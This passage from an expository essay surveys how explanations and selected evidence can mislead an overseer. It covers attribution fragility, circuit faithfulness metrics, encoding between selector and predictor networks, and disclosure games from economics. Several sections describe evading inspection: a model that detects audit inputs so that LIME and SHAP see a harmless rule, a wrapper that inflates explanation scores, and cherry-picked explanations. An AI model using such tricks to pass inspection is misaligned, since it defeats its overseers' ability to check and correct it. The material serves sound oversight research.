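LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score each feature by its importance to the prediction. A selector can show the judge the highest-scoring features. A separate worry is that the scores may be unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) show in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can drastically change the scores without changing the predicted label. An overseer could therefore receive two quite different explanations of the same verdict on what looks like the same image.

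That doesn't make either explanation wrong. An applicant with eight passes has 28 sets of six that would each guarantee approval, and a tiny change to the file may make a program pick a different set. Some instability may be unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Fokkema and colleagues about advice on how to change a decision. Near the boundary between two verdicts, the right advice can switch abruptly, so scores that change only gradually from case to case can give the wrong advice there.

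A later paper, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, gives theoretical limits on how much feature scores can vary when the input or the model changes. The limits apply to methods that score features by removing them, such as LIME and SHAP. Steady scores can still be uninformative about what the model does.

### What importance scores can't reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who sees only the scores for a case and wants to know how the model behaves near that case, for instance whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chances. They prove that for a large family of methods, the scores may be no more useful than random guessing.

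The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

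Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income alone, and the baseline is a single applicant who earns 50,000 and gets 60 points. Another applicant earns 30,000 and gets 50 points, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be −10. In one model, the score rises by a point per thousand around 30,000 and then more slowly until it reaches 60. In another, it falls by a point per thousand between 25,000 and 35,000 and then climbs to 60. The attribution is −10 in both models, but a small pay rise would increase the lower earner's score in the first and reduce it in the second.

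The proof applies this idea to any case and any feature. It assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line segments outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds how well any rule for reading the scores can tell a model whose output rises from one whose output falls. The rule's worst-case chances of recognising each kind of model add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

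The theorem concerns the worst case, but real models come from training, not from an adversary, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined models that were not chosen to make the scores fail. For a simple family of random one-variable polynomials, they prove that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time around its actual value, and compared the resulting outputs with what the scores suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that describe the model only near the case, including the model's plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

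There are still several ways to learn about a model. The scores are reliable if the model is linear, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also test directly whether, for example, changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this test becomes impractical for large groups.

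The theorem does not undermine the stability rate, because sampling estimates the rate by running the classifier on the revealed features, not by relying on the scores. An overseer can therefore use the scores to find candidate features, as long as somebody then tests those features on the model.

### Pixels that convince only the model

A subset can pass such a test and still be useless to the person who has to judge it. *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers remained confident after the researchers blanked out 95% of each picture, leaving about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. People could not make out anything meaningful in those pixels.

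Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. The remaining pixels were unchanged from the photograph, and their patterns were statistically valid within the dataset and enough on their own for high accuracy on its test pictures. This makes the problem hard to detect by measuring accuracy. A classifier may recognise ships from a few pixels at the edge of the frame and do well until it is given ships photographed differently.

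A person who sees only 50 scattered pixels has to guess whether the picture shows a ship, however confident the classifier is. Adding pixels until the classifier's prediction is stable may not help her, because the prediction can be stable on a pattern that means nothing to her. A selector who tests features on a model and then shows them to a person has to test them on people too.

### Can a small part of a network reproduce its behaviour?

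Researchers who study the internals of networks run the same kind of test on components instead of pixels. A circuit is a small part of a network, such as a set of neurons or the connections between them, that supposedly produces some behaviour by itself. To test this, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. They must replace each disabled part's output with some value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Alternatives include the part's average output over a set of reference inputs (mean ablation) and its output on some other input (resample ablation).

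*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour lost when everything is disabled that returns when only the circuit runs. If some measure of the behaviour is 10 for the intact model, 2 with everything disabled and 8 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. Completeness tests whether the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is disabled. A faithful circuit can fail this test if the network has a second route to the same answer.

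*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much a circuit's score depends on the replacement values. The paper re-examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The researchers who identified the circuit used mean ablation on whole components and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of this preference. Resample ablation gave lower scores. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version that best matched the circuit's original description. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

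Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. An overseer who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer therefore can't rely on the circuit's average score.

Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny networks that researchers compile from a known program instead of training, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One of these networks calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in it carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the information, but not if the value is replaced with the one from another input (resampling), because that changes nothing. Three automatic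 methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on two such networks because they used resampling, while the answer key was based on replacing values with zero. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match, all three methods found the circuits perfectly.

The replacement values determine part of what the circuit has to do. Averages and resampled values preserve what the reference inputs have in common. In the flower example, this includes the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zeros, the circuit would also have to compute that a name is needed. Likewise, a judge who already knows the background to a case needs fewer features than one who doesn't, so a claim that a few features are enough should state what the judge already knows.

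Newer studies have not settled on one test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, which replaces the disabled parts' outputs with their average, and states that its circuits are by no means maximally faithful. In early results, a stricter requirement that replaces those outputs with values from the full range of training text was much harder to meet. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used resample ablation and compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But this test is easy to pass, because a few random connections will seldom do anything useful.

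The circuit itself can also change when researchers use slightly different examples to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a search method on 1,000 random selections of the examples and keeping only the components that the method includes almost every time. With their usual settings for images, adding, removing or swapping one example provably leaves the circuit unchanged, and larger sets of examples allow stronger guarantees. They contrast this with work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), who use verifiers to prove that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input, but only for small networks. The certificate from Anani and colleagues covers which components make up the circuit, not how well the circuit would perform with other replacement values.

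Anani and colleagues' image circuits also show that a circuit can score highly without faithfully copying the full network. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, circuits for 100 kinds of object recognised their own kind in 95% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, compared with 78% for the full network. On a harder collection, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 87% of the pictures. Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to removing misleading features, such as neurons that respond to wrists when the object is a digital watch. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own kind of object, so a crocodile circuit would get a perfect score even if it answered "crocodile" to every picture.

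## How can true features mislead when someone chooses them?

Suppose the selector at the bank reads all ten results but shows the judge only one. He shows her check one if the applicant should get the loan and check two if not. After enough cases, she learns to approve whenever she sees check one, even if the applicant failed it. She is right every time, although a single result is weak evidence about an applicant. This is encoding, which means conveying the answer through the choice of features instead of their content. The judge has adopted the selector's verdict, so she cannot tell if he makes a mistake or lies.

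### How two networks develop a code

Such a code can appear without anyone planning it. Some explanation methods jointly train a selector network, which picks a few features from each case, and a predictor network, which classifies the case from those features alone. Training rewards correct answers and penalises each additional feature, in the hope that the selector will learn to pick the features that matter.

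Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector and predictor trained together do better by using the choice of features as a code. If the features fully determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible pair reveals at most one feature per case. The selector works out the class from the complete input and reveals the feature that stands for that class, whatever the feature's value. If the features leave some doubt about the class, the selector can use different combinations of features to signal different probabilities, and even 20 features allow more than a million combinations.

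Jethani and colleagues also found codes in their experiments. L2X, a method of this kind, had to pick one of the 784 pixels in each picture of a handwritten digit. Its predictor then named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, almost as often as a network that saw the whole picture (97.8%). When they gave the same pixels to a predictor that had not trained with the selector, accuracy was 11.4%, about as good as guessing. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% in the same test. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected parts of an X-ray were enough for a diagnosis, and L2X came last on average.

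A code can also stand in for a feature that determines which other features matter. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, can be such a feature in patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the better guide to the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better when it is normal. A selector that shows the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others therefore reveals the troponin result without showing it. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, L2X and two similar methods showed that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent codes by training the predictor on random selections, always showed it.

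### Sea for boats, sky for islands

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates encoding with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. If the selector shows a patch of sea from every boat picture and a patch of sky from every island picture, the predictor can classify every picture correctly.

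The precision of a feature is the share of cases containing it that belong to the class it is used to indicate. With equal numbers of boats and islands, sea has a precision of 50% as a sign of a boat, so a patch of sea is no evidence of one. High accuracy therefore does not show that the selected features are sufficient, because the selector may have used the answer to choose them and the predictor may have learned which features it chooses for each class. Wäldchen and colleagues propose adding a hostile selector that exploits such learned patterns, a check that is missing when one selector works alone.

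A predictor that has learned the code is like a sceptical judge who knows the selection rule perfectly. A selection-naive judge would give the boat a probability of 50%. Naivety made the judge overconfident in the loan example, but it is useful here because a naive judge can't read the code.

### Testing for a code

The simplest tests run the original model on parts of the input. A sufficiency score compares the model's confidence on the selected features alone with its confidence on the whole input. A comprehensiveness score measures how much confidence the model loses when those features are removed.

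Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how easily a developer can inflate both scores. They wrapped a model for film reviews in a program that detects whether it has received a full review, the highlighted words or the remaining words. The program passes on the model's usual output for full reviews, but for fragments it reports whatever confidence gives the best score. For one method of highlighting, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although neither the predictions nor the highlights on full reviews had changed. With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best method without it.

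Another test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the selected features from every case and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model does badly, the deleted features presumably mattered. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example where this test fails. Someone flips three coins, A, B and C. The label matches A 90% of the time when C lands heads, and B 90% of the time when C lands tails. The selector shows A when C is heads and B when C is tails, but never shows C. The two remaining coins contain no information about the label, so ROAR gives this selection its best score, even though the selection hides a coin that the judge needs. ROAR may also underrate some methods. Many popular explanation methods scored no better than random selection on it, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining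 Scheme* (2025) attributes that result mainly to an unrealistic assumption in the test.

The coins also illustrate the definition of encoding that Puli and colleagues propose. A judge who sees that A is heads, and thinks chance picked it, should give the label "heads" a probability of 70%, the average of 90% (if C is heads) and 50% (if C is tails). A judge who knows the rule can tell from the choice of A that C is heads, so her answer is 90%. A selection encodes if the fact that the selector chose these features changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows their values:

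P(label | values shown, selector chose these features) ≠ P(label | values shown)

If the selector showed both C and the coin it points to, both judges would answer 90% and the selection would not encode. The definition allows the selector's choice to depend on hidden features, as long as the choice adds no information about the label beyond what the shown features provide.

EVAL-X, the independent predictor in the experiments with digits and X-rays, is a network that acts as a naive judge. It trains on cases with randomly hidden features, so it has no code to learn, which is why it exposed the single pixels. It does worse on the coins, where it gives the encoding selector a higher score. Whichever coin it sees, it predicts with 70% confidence that the label matches. That prediction is right 90% of the time when the selector always picks the relevant coin, but only 70% of the time when the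 selector always shows A and so encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable, and then an encoding selection may outscore one that does not encode. This will be common, since selectors exist to keep the number of features small.

A selector can also target EVAL-X directly. Hsia and colleagues took a model's prediction for each film review and highlighted the words most typical of the predicted class, whether or not the model had relied on them. With ten such words, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the model itself, close enough to escape detection by their criterion. The gap nearly disappeared with 100 words, and with access to EVAL-X's internals, they needed only one word per review.

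Puli and colleagues' test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any information about the label that the choice of features reveals beyond their values. If the penalty is heavy enough, every selection that encodes the label this way scores below every selection that doesn't. They tried the test on composite images of two animal pictures, where a colour determined which picture decided the label. STRIPE-X flagged REAL-X, the method meant to prevent such encoding. When REAL-X could show only a quarter of each image, it always showed the relevant animal and never the colour.

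Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The model had to judge the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film. A reader of the list would think the adjective alone was enough to judge the film.

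STRIPE-X uses trained models to estimate the probabilities, and errors in those estimates can make it miss a code or penalise a selection that has none. It also applies to selected parts of an input, not to free-text explanations. A selection without a code can still be useless. If a selector shows check one for every applicant, the choice encodes nothing, but a judge who sees only that check can't tell whether five other checks were passes.

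### Leaving out the evidence against

Features can carry real information and still mislead. LIME, SHAP and most other attribution methods explain one class at a time, for example by scoring the words in a patient's notes that point towards readmission to hospital. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) give the example of a note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission may be 55% based on the full notes, but it may look like 80% without the word "denies".

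Label leakage occurs when a selection method knows the correct answer and picks features to fit it. The selected features can then predict the answer better than the full file does. Features selected without knowledge of the answer cannot do this on average, so such a result is a warning sign. Jethani and colleagues found this result for many of the seven methods they tested on heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge notes. Errors in the evaluating model can also make selected features score higher than the full file. But the gap was much smaller for methods that cannot leak the answer, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

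Giving the method the model's prediction instead of the correct answer prevents leakage on average, but the prediction can still look too certain in individual cases. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52% and highlights only the passages that point towards death. A doctor with no time to read the rest would miss the reassuring ones. Jethani and colleagues recommend choosing features that keep the probability of every class close to its value on the full file. In their tests, methods built on this idea did better on average on the heart traces and retinal photographs, but LIME and a variant of SHAP scored best on the discharge notes.

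### Models built to pass inspection

None of this requires bad intent, but a developer with something to hide can also mislead deliberately. LIME and SHAP alter an input in many ways and record how the model's output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploit this by training a detector to tell altered inputs from real ones. Their model applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule, based on some other feature, to the rest. A regulator who inspects the model with LIME or SHAP therefore mostly sees the harmless rule.

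The researchers tested the attack on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities and German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. With one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy first in 100% of cases for the defendants and the communities and in 91% for the loan applicants. With SHAP, the attack displaced race or gender from first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases, respectively. For the loan applicants, the decoy was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. For the other two datasets, it was an artificial feature they created to be unrelated to race.

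The disguise worked less well against SHAP. When the harmless rule combined two decoys, the success rate was 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The detector also sometimes mistook real cases for altered ones, so the disguised model agreed with the discriminatory rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset. The disguise against LIME changed no decisions.

The attack fails if the detector cannot recognise the altered inputs, so an inspector could defend against it by making those inputs more realistic. To do that, she needs a good model of real cases, which she may not have. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, and researchers are still working on others. A simpler check is to compare the model's decisions on real cases across racial groups, because the disguise has to leave those decisions largely discriminatory to serve the developer's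 purpose.

### Picking the explanation that suits

A developer often doesn't need to tamper with the model, because ordinary explanation methods already disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One reported that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The researchers then compared six methods. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had the same word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP largely agreed, but the rankings from two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001.

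In a follow-up survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve such conflicts either gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or were some form of "I don't know". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more. That would leave a developer less to choose from, but methods can agree and still be wrong, for example by ranking the same decoy first.

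Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the problem has no technical solution when the provider of an explanation has an interest in the outcome. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, and the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. It can also choose between models that make almost the same decisions but have different explanations. Each choice can be defensible by itself. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason against which an examiner could check the bank's explanation.

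Their experiments show how much room this leaves. On the German loan data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations (changes to the application that would have reversed the decision) for every applicant. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same kind of model trained on random labels.

To check the bank's explanations, an examiner must be able to run the model on cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that if she can do that, she should ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination herself. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much such testing can establish. They also limit their argument to situations with conflicts of interest, and think explanations are useful to developers looking for faults in their own models.

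Methods such as LIME and SHAP leave room to choose which features to show, and so does a provably sufficient subset. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who fails five checks and also anyone from a certain postcode. If an applicant meets both conditions, the bank can show only the five failures. These are true and guarantee the refusal, but they would not lead an examiner to the postcode rule.

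One remedy is to agree in advance on how to choose what to reveal. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that would be better by an agreed criterion. In its example, Bob says he prefers explanations that change few features, but he gives Alice one that changes more because the one with fewer changes would have revealed that the decision depended on gender. Alice can hold Bob to the criterion he stated, but proving that he broke it requires finding the explanation he withheld, which again depends on access to the model.

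### Telling the faults apart

True features can mislead in three ways, which need different checks. They may carry no information, they may carry information but be unrepresentative of the case, or they may correctly represent a model that is wrong.

A patch of sea carries no information about whether the picture shows a boat, so a judge who has never worked with the selector will do no better than chance, however many such patches she sees.

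The words "chest pain" carry information even when the full phrase in the note is "denies chest pain", so a test with an independent judge may not detect the problem. The problem shows when the judge sees more of the note, because the word "denies" changes her estimate. Seeing the strongest opposing evidence would help her, as would knowing that the selector had to follow a fixed rule.

In the loan model that approves by postcode, the postcode passes both of these checks when they use the model's outputs. Puli and colleagues point out that their definition works equally well with the model's outputs or with labels from the data, and that researchers often confuse the two. A judge deciding whether the applicant deserves the loan should test the postcode against the results of the ten checks.

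## What can an overseer infer from evidence that interested parties chose?

A judge can correct for an advocate's selection of evidence if she knows how he selects it, but an advocate who expects this correction may select differently. Economists study this interaction in models of verifiable disclosure, where an informed advocate can withhold evidence but can't forge it, and the judge knows which verdict he wants. How much she learns depends largely on what she knows about the evidence he could have shown.

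### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose an inspector gives every used car a score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally likely, and each seller may show the report or hide it. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If no seller showed a report, buyers would pay 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. The remaining cars would then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average would then fall to 2, leading sellers with a 3 to show theirs, and then to 1.5, leading sellers with a 2 to do the same. In the end, only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show the report, so buyers can infer that a hidden report means a score of 1.

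The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and the process is known as unravelling. It depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information and wants to prove that the car is good (Gao 2023, *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*). The seller must also be able to prove any true claim (Jiang, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*).

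Suppose the bank's judge has time for six checks instead of five. An advocate whose client has six or more passes will show six and win approval. If he shows only five, a sceptical judge concludes that he has no sixth, and refuses. A naive judge who saw the same five passes would still think approval had a 97% chance of being right.

The sceptical judge now reaches the same verdict on every applicant as she would with the full file. She doesn't learn everything in it, since an advocate with ten passes can stop after showing six, but the rest would not change her verdict.

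### When the judge does not know what evidence exists

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how unravelling fails if a seller may have no report to show. Suppose the inspector has seen only half of the cars, and a seller without a report can't prove that he has none. A silent seller may have an uninspected car, with an expected score of 5.5, or a bad report. Sellers with scores of 1 to 4 hide their reports, those with 5 or more show them, and buyers pay about 4.64 for a car without a report. The seller of a car that scored 1 gets far more than it is worth, while sellers of uninspected cars get less than those cars are worth on average. If nine cars in ten have reports, only sellers with scores of 1 or 2 hide them, and the price without a report falls to about 2.93.

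Missing evidence can also hurt honest applicants at the bank. Suppose half of all files have lost five of their ten results at random, and nobody can prove the loss. If an advocate shows only five passes when six are allowed, the file may be incomplete, with passes for all five surviving results, or complete, with exactly five passes. The complete file is about eight times as likely, so approval would be right only 11% of the time. The sceptical judge therefore refuses, even though 31 out of 32 applicants with such incomplete files deserve the loan.

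Gao finds a similar pattern for large datasets when the judge doesn't know how much data the sender collected. A sender with unfavourable data can delete observations until the rest looks like a complete dataset from a better situation. This helps senders who have plenty of data and a weak case, and harms those who have little data or a strong case. The advantage disappears as the judge becomes certain how much data the sender collected.

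A sender who can keep producing evidence creates the same uncertainty. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a company that reports one drug trial and may then run others in private. If doctors know that it can run at most three more, the company can prove that it is hiding nothing by running and disclosing all three, even if they are uninformative. If doctors don't know the limit, they may not be reassured however many trials the company discloses. Legal duties to report are an imperfect remedy, as Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials with such a duty met the one-year deadline.

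Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it accepts outside money. Investors don't know when it started, so the manager can cut off the early part of the record. In equilibrium, he sometimes leaves early losses in, because managers with much worse records can show the same shortened record. Investors therefore discount it, and cutting the losses gains him nothing.

Evidence passed along a chain of people can become more selective as communication improves. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, model a chain in which each person receives some evidence, adds an observation and decides what to pass on. Each wants the next person to be optimistic, as a manager might when telling new workers that effort pays off. When messages almost always get through, people pass on only the most favourable kind of evidence, at least in the equilibria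 that Antić and Pei consider reasonable. This is because the recipient also infers from each good observation that the chain is longer and has probably hidden more bad ones, so only very good observations are worth passing on.

### When the advocate may show only a few items

A judge may know exactly how much evidence exists but not have time to examine all of it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) study this case with an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A appears on 45% of the balls if the urn is red and 10% if it is yellow. The other balls carry B, C or D, and D is the strongest sign of yellow. A sender sees the urn's colour and *N* balls drawn from it, and may show up to *K* of them to a receiver, who estimates the probability that the urn is red. The higher the estimate, the more the sender earns.

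If the sender has one ball and shows an A, the receiver should estimate 82%. If he has ten balls and shows the best one, the right estimate after seeing an A falls to 60%, because even ten balls from a yellow urn include at least one A 65% of the time. With 50 balls, almost every sender has an A, so the right estimate is 50%, the same as before the receiver saw anything. Farina and colleagues prove that for any fixed *K*, the evidence shown becomes worthless as the pool grows.

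Selection by an interested party can also make evidence more informative than a random draw. A sender with ten balls from a red urn has at least three As about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for a yellow urn. The receiver can therefore infer something about all ten balls from seeing three As, and a sender's failure to show three is evidence of a yellow urn. Farina and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate. In theory, this correlation is 0.69 when the sender has exactly three balls, 0.84 when he shows the best three of ten, and 0.22 when he shows the best three of 50.

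In this model, an overseer always gains by enlarging *K*, for example by asking for two letters of recommendation instead of one. Shrinking the pool by dictating which items the sender must report can help or harm, because it also removes what the receiver could have inferred from the sender's choice.

The sender's own knowledge also complicates inference, because his decision to show a document may be more informative than the document itself. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) find that hard evidence may mislead a court when a litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value.

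### Two advocates who want opposite verdicts

Scepticism requires the judge to know a good deal about the advocate's aims and evidence. In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between interested parties could replace that knowledge. Their answer requires that the parties know the facts and can prove them, and that whenever the judge is about to reach a wrong verdict, at least one party prefers the full-information verdict. That party will then present the missing facts and prevent the wrong verdict.

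The loan meets these conditions if one advocate wants approval, another wants refusal, both have seen the whole file, and each may show six results. Whenever approval is right, the first can show six passes, and whenever refusal is right, the second can show five failures. The judge doesn't need to know which advocate wants which decision. But if both advocates earn a commission on approved loans, neither will show the failures, so having a second advocate doesn't help her. A second advocate also doesn't help if each may show only four results, because four results can't prove that either decision is right.

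Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi showed in 1995 that the parties may need much less proof if they share the same information, have conflicting interests and can also make claims. Suppose the first advocate names six checks and claims that his client passed them all. If the claim is false, the opponent can refute it by showing one failure. A judge who believes the claim unless the opponent refutes it reaches the right verdict after seeing at most one result. The parties must be able to refute any false claim, but no party needs to be able to prove the whole truth. This works because the advocates can make claims about results that the judge never sees. Feature debates don't allow such claims.

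### Which facts should count?

A judge who can hear only a few facts may do better by announcing in advance which combinations will persuade her. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied how to choose such rules so that the judge makes as few mistakes as possible. A smaller bank can illustrate their approach. It runs five checks, each of which an applicant is equally likely to pass or fail, and it should approve applicants who pass at least three. The judge has time to hear two results.

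Suppose an overseer wants to approve only candidates who pass at least three of five checks, but each candidate chooses just two results to show her. If she approves anyone who shows two passes, she wrongly approves the ten patterns with exactly two passes, out of 32 possible patterns. She can make fewer mistakes by announcing that both passes must come from checks one to three or both from checks four and five. Anyone with three passes can still qualify, because at least two of them must be in the same group. Only four of the ten two-pass patterns qualify, so the number of mistakes falls to four.

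The rule rejects a showing of passes on checks three and four, though they are no weaker as evidence than passes on checks one and two. An applicant who shows them reveals that he has no acceptable pair, and so at most two passes. The judge also has no reason to break her promise afterwards, since approval is right for 16 of the 20 patterns that meet the rule and refusal is right for all 12 that don't. Gao credits Glazer and Rubinstein with showing in 2006 that, more generally, a judge can achieve the best result without binding herself to a rule.

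An opponent can reduce the mistakes further even if the judge still sees only two results. Glazer and Rubinstein considered debates in which one side makes an argument and the other may reply only with certain counterarguments. At the small bank, the advocate would show one pass, and the opponent could answer with a failure from a list that depends on that pass:

| The advocate shows a pass on | The opponent may answer with a failure on |
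|---|---|
| Check 1 | Check 2 |
| Check 2 | Check 3 or 5 |
| Check 3 | Check 4 |
| Check 4 | Check 2 or 5 |
| Check 5 | Check 1 or 4 |

The judge approves if the opponent has no permitted answer, and she makes mistakes on three of the 32 possible patterns of passes and failures. She wrongly approves the applicant who passed only checks one and two and the one who passed only three and four, and she wrongly refuses the one who passed one, three and five. No other list of permitted answers does better. This rule depends on everyone knowing it in advance and on the judge knowing how likely each pattern is. If most applicants had exactly two passes, she would need different lists.

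### Opposed selection before a naive judge

A judge who takes the evidence at face value may still be right if two advocates select it in opposite directions. Suppose she approves when at least 60% of the results she sees are passes, and each advocate can show any number of results. One shows every pass and the other shows every failure, so she sees the whole file and reaches the full-information judgment.

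If each side can show only three results, she sees three passes and three failures for every applicant who has at least three of each. This equal limit makes the evidence look evenly balanced when it isn't, so she refuses applicants with six or seven passes who should get the loan.

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which both litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and present only part of it. The jury treats that part as a random sample and starts with prior beliefs that favour one side. It still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that critics may have exaggerated the harm done by biased juries and their simple rules of thumb. If one litigant finds evidence too expensive to produce, however, the result doesn't apply, because the jury sees only the other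 side's selection.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask how an institution should divide attention between two sides when it can't force either to disclose. They imagine a panel that presents studies of a policy to an audience. One research organisation wants the audience's estimate to be high and another wants it low. The audience averages the results it sees and draws no conclusion from missing ones.

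In one example, each study's result is 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5, so the average of all studies is 5. If the panel shows equal numbers of 9s from one organisation and 4s from the other, the results the audience sees average 6.5.

Suppose instead that each organisation has 100 studies and that the panel reserves one slot of equal size for each study. An organisation may leave a slot empty but can't use it for anything else. Each has about 20 studies with a result of 9 and 80 with a result of 4. The first fills 20 slots with its 9s, the second fills 80 slots with its 4s, and the average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5. Neither could do better, because the first would lower the average by hiding a 9 or showing a 4, and the second would raise it by hiding a 4 or showing a 9. The audience gets the right answer because the two sides had the same number of slots but filled very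 different numbers of them.

The example works because the total deviation above a mean always equals the total deviation below it. Here, 20 results are 4 points above the mean and 80 are 1 point below it. Cao and Sun prove that with many studies, equal exposure leads to the right average for any distribution of results, however lopsided, provided that both organisations draw from the same distribution.

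If each organisation can move its unused exposure to the studies it does show, half of all the exposure goes to 9s and half to 4s, so the average is again 6.5. It would still be 6.5 if four studies in five had a result of 9 and the true average were 8. More generally, when results always span the same range and each side can reassign all its unused exposure, each side shows only its most extreme results. In a large pool, the audience's estimate then depends on the ends of the range and on how the panel divided exposure, but not on the true average. Even with the best division, the estimate is no more accurate than a fixed guess made without evidence.

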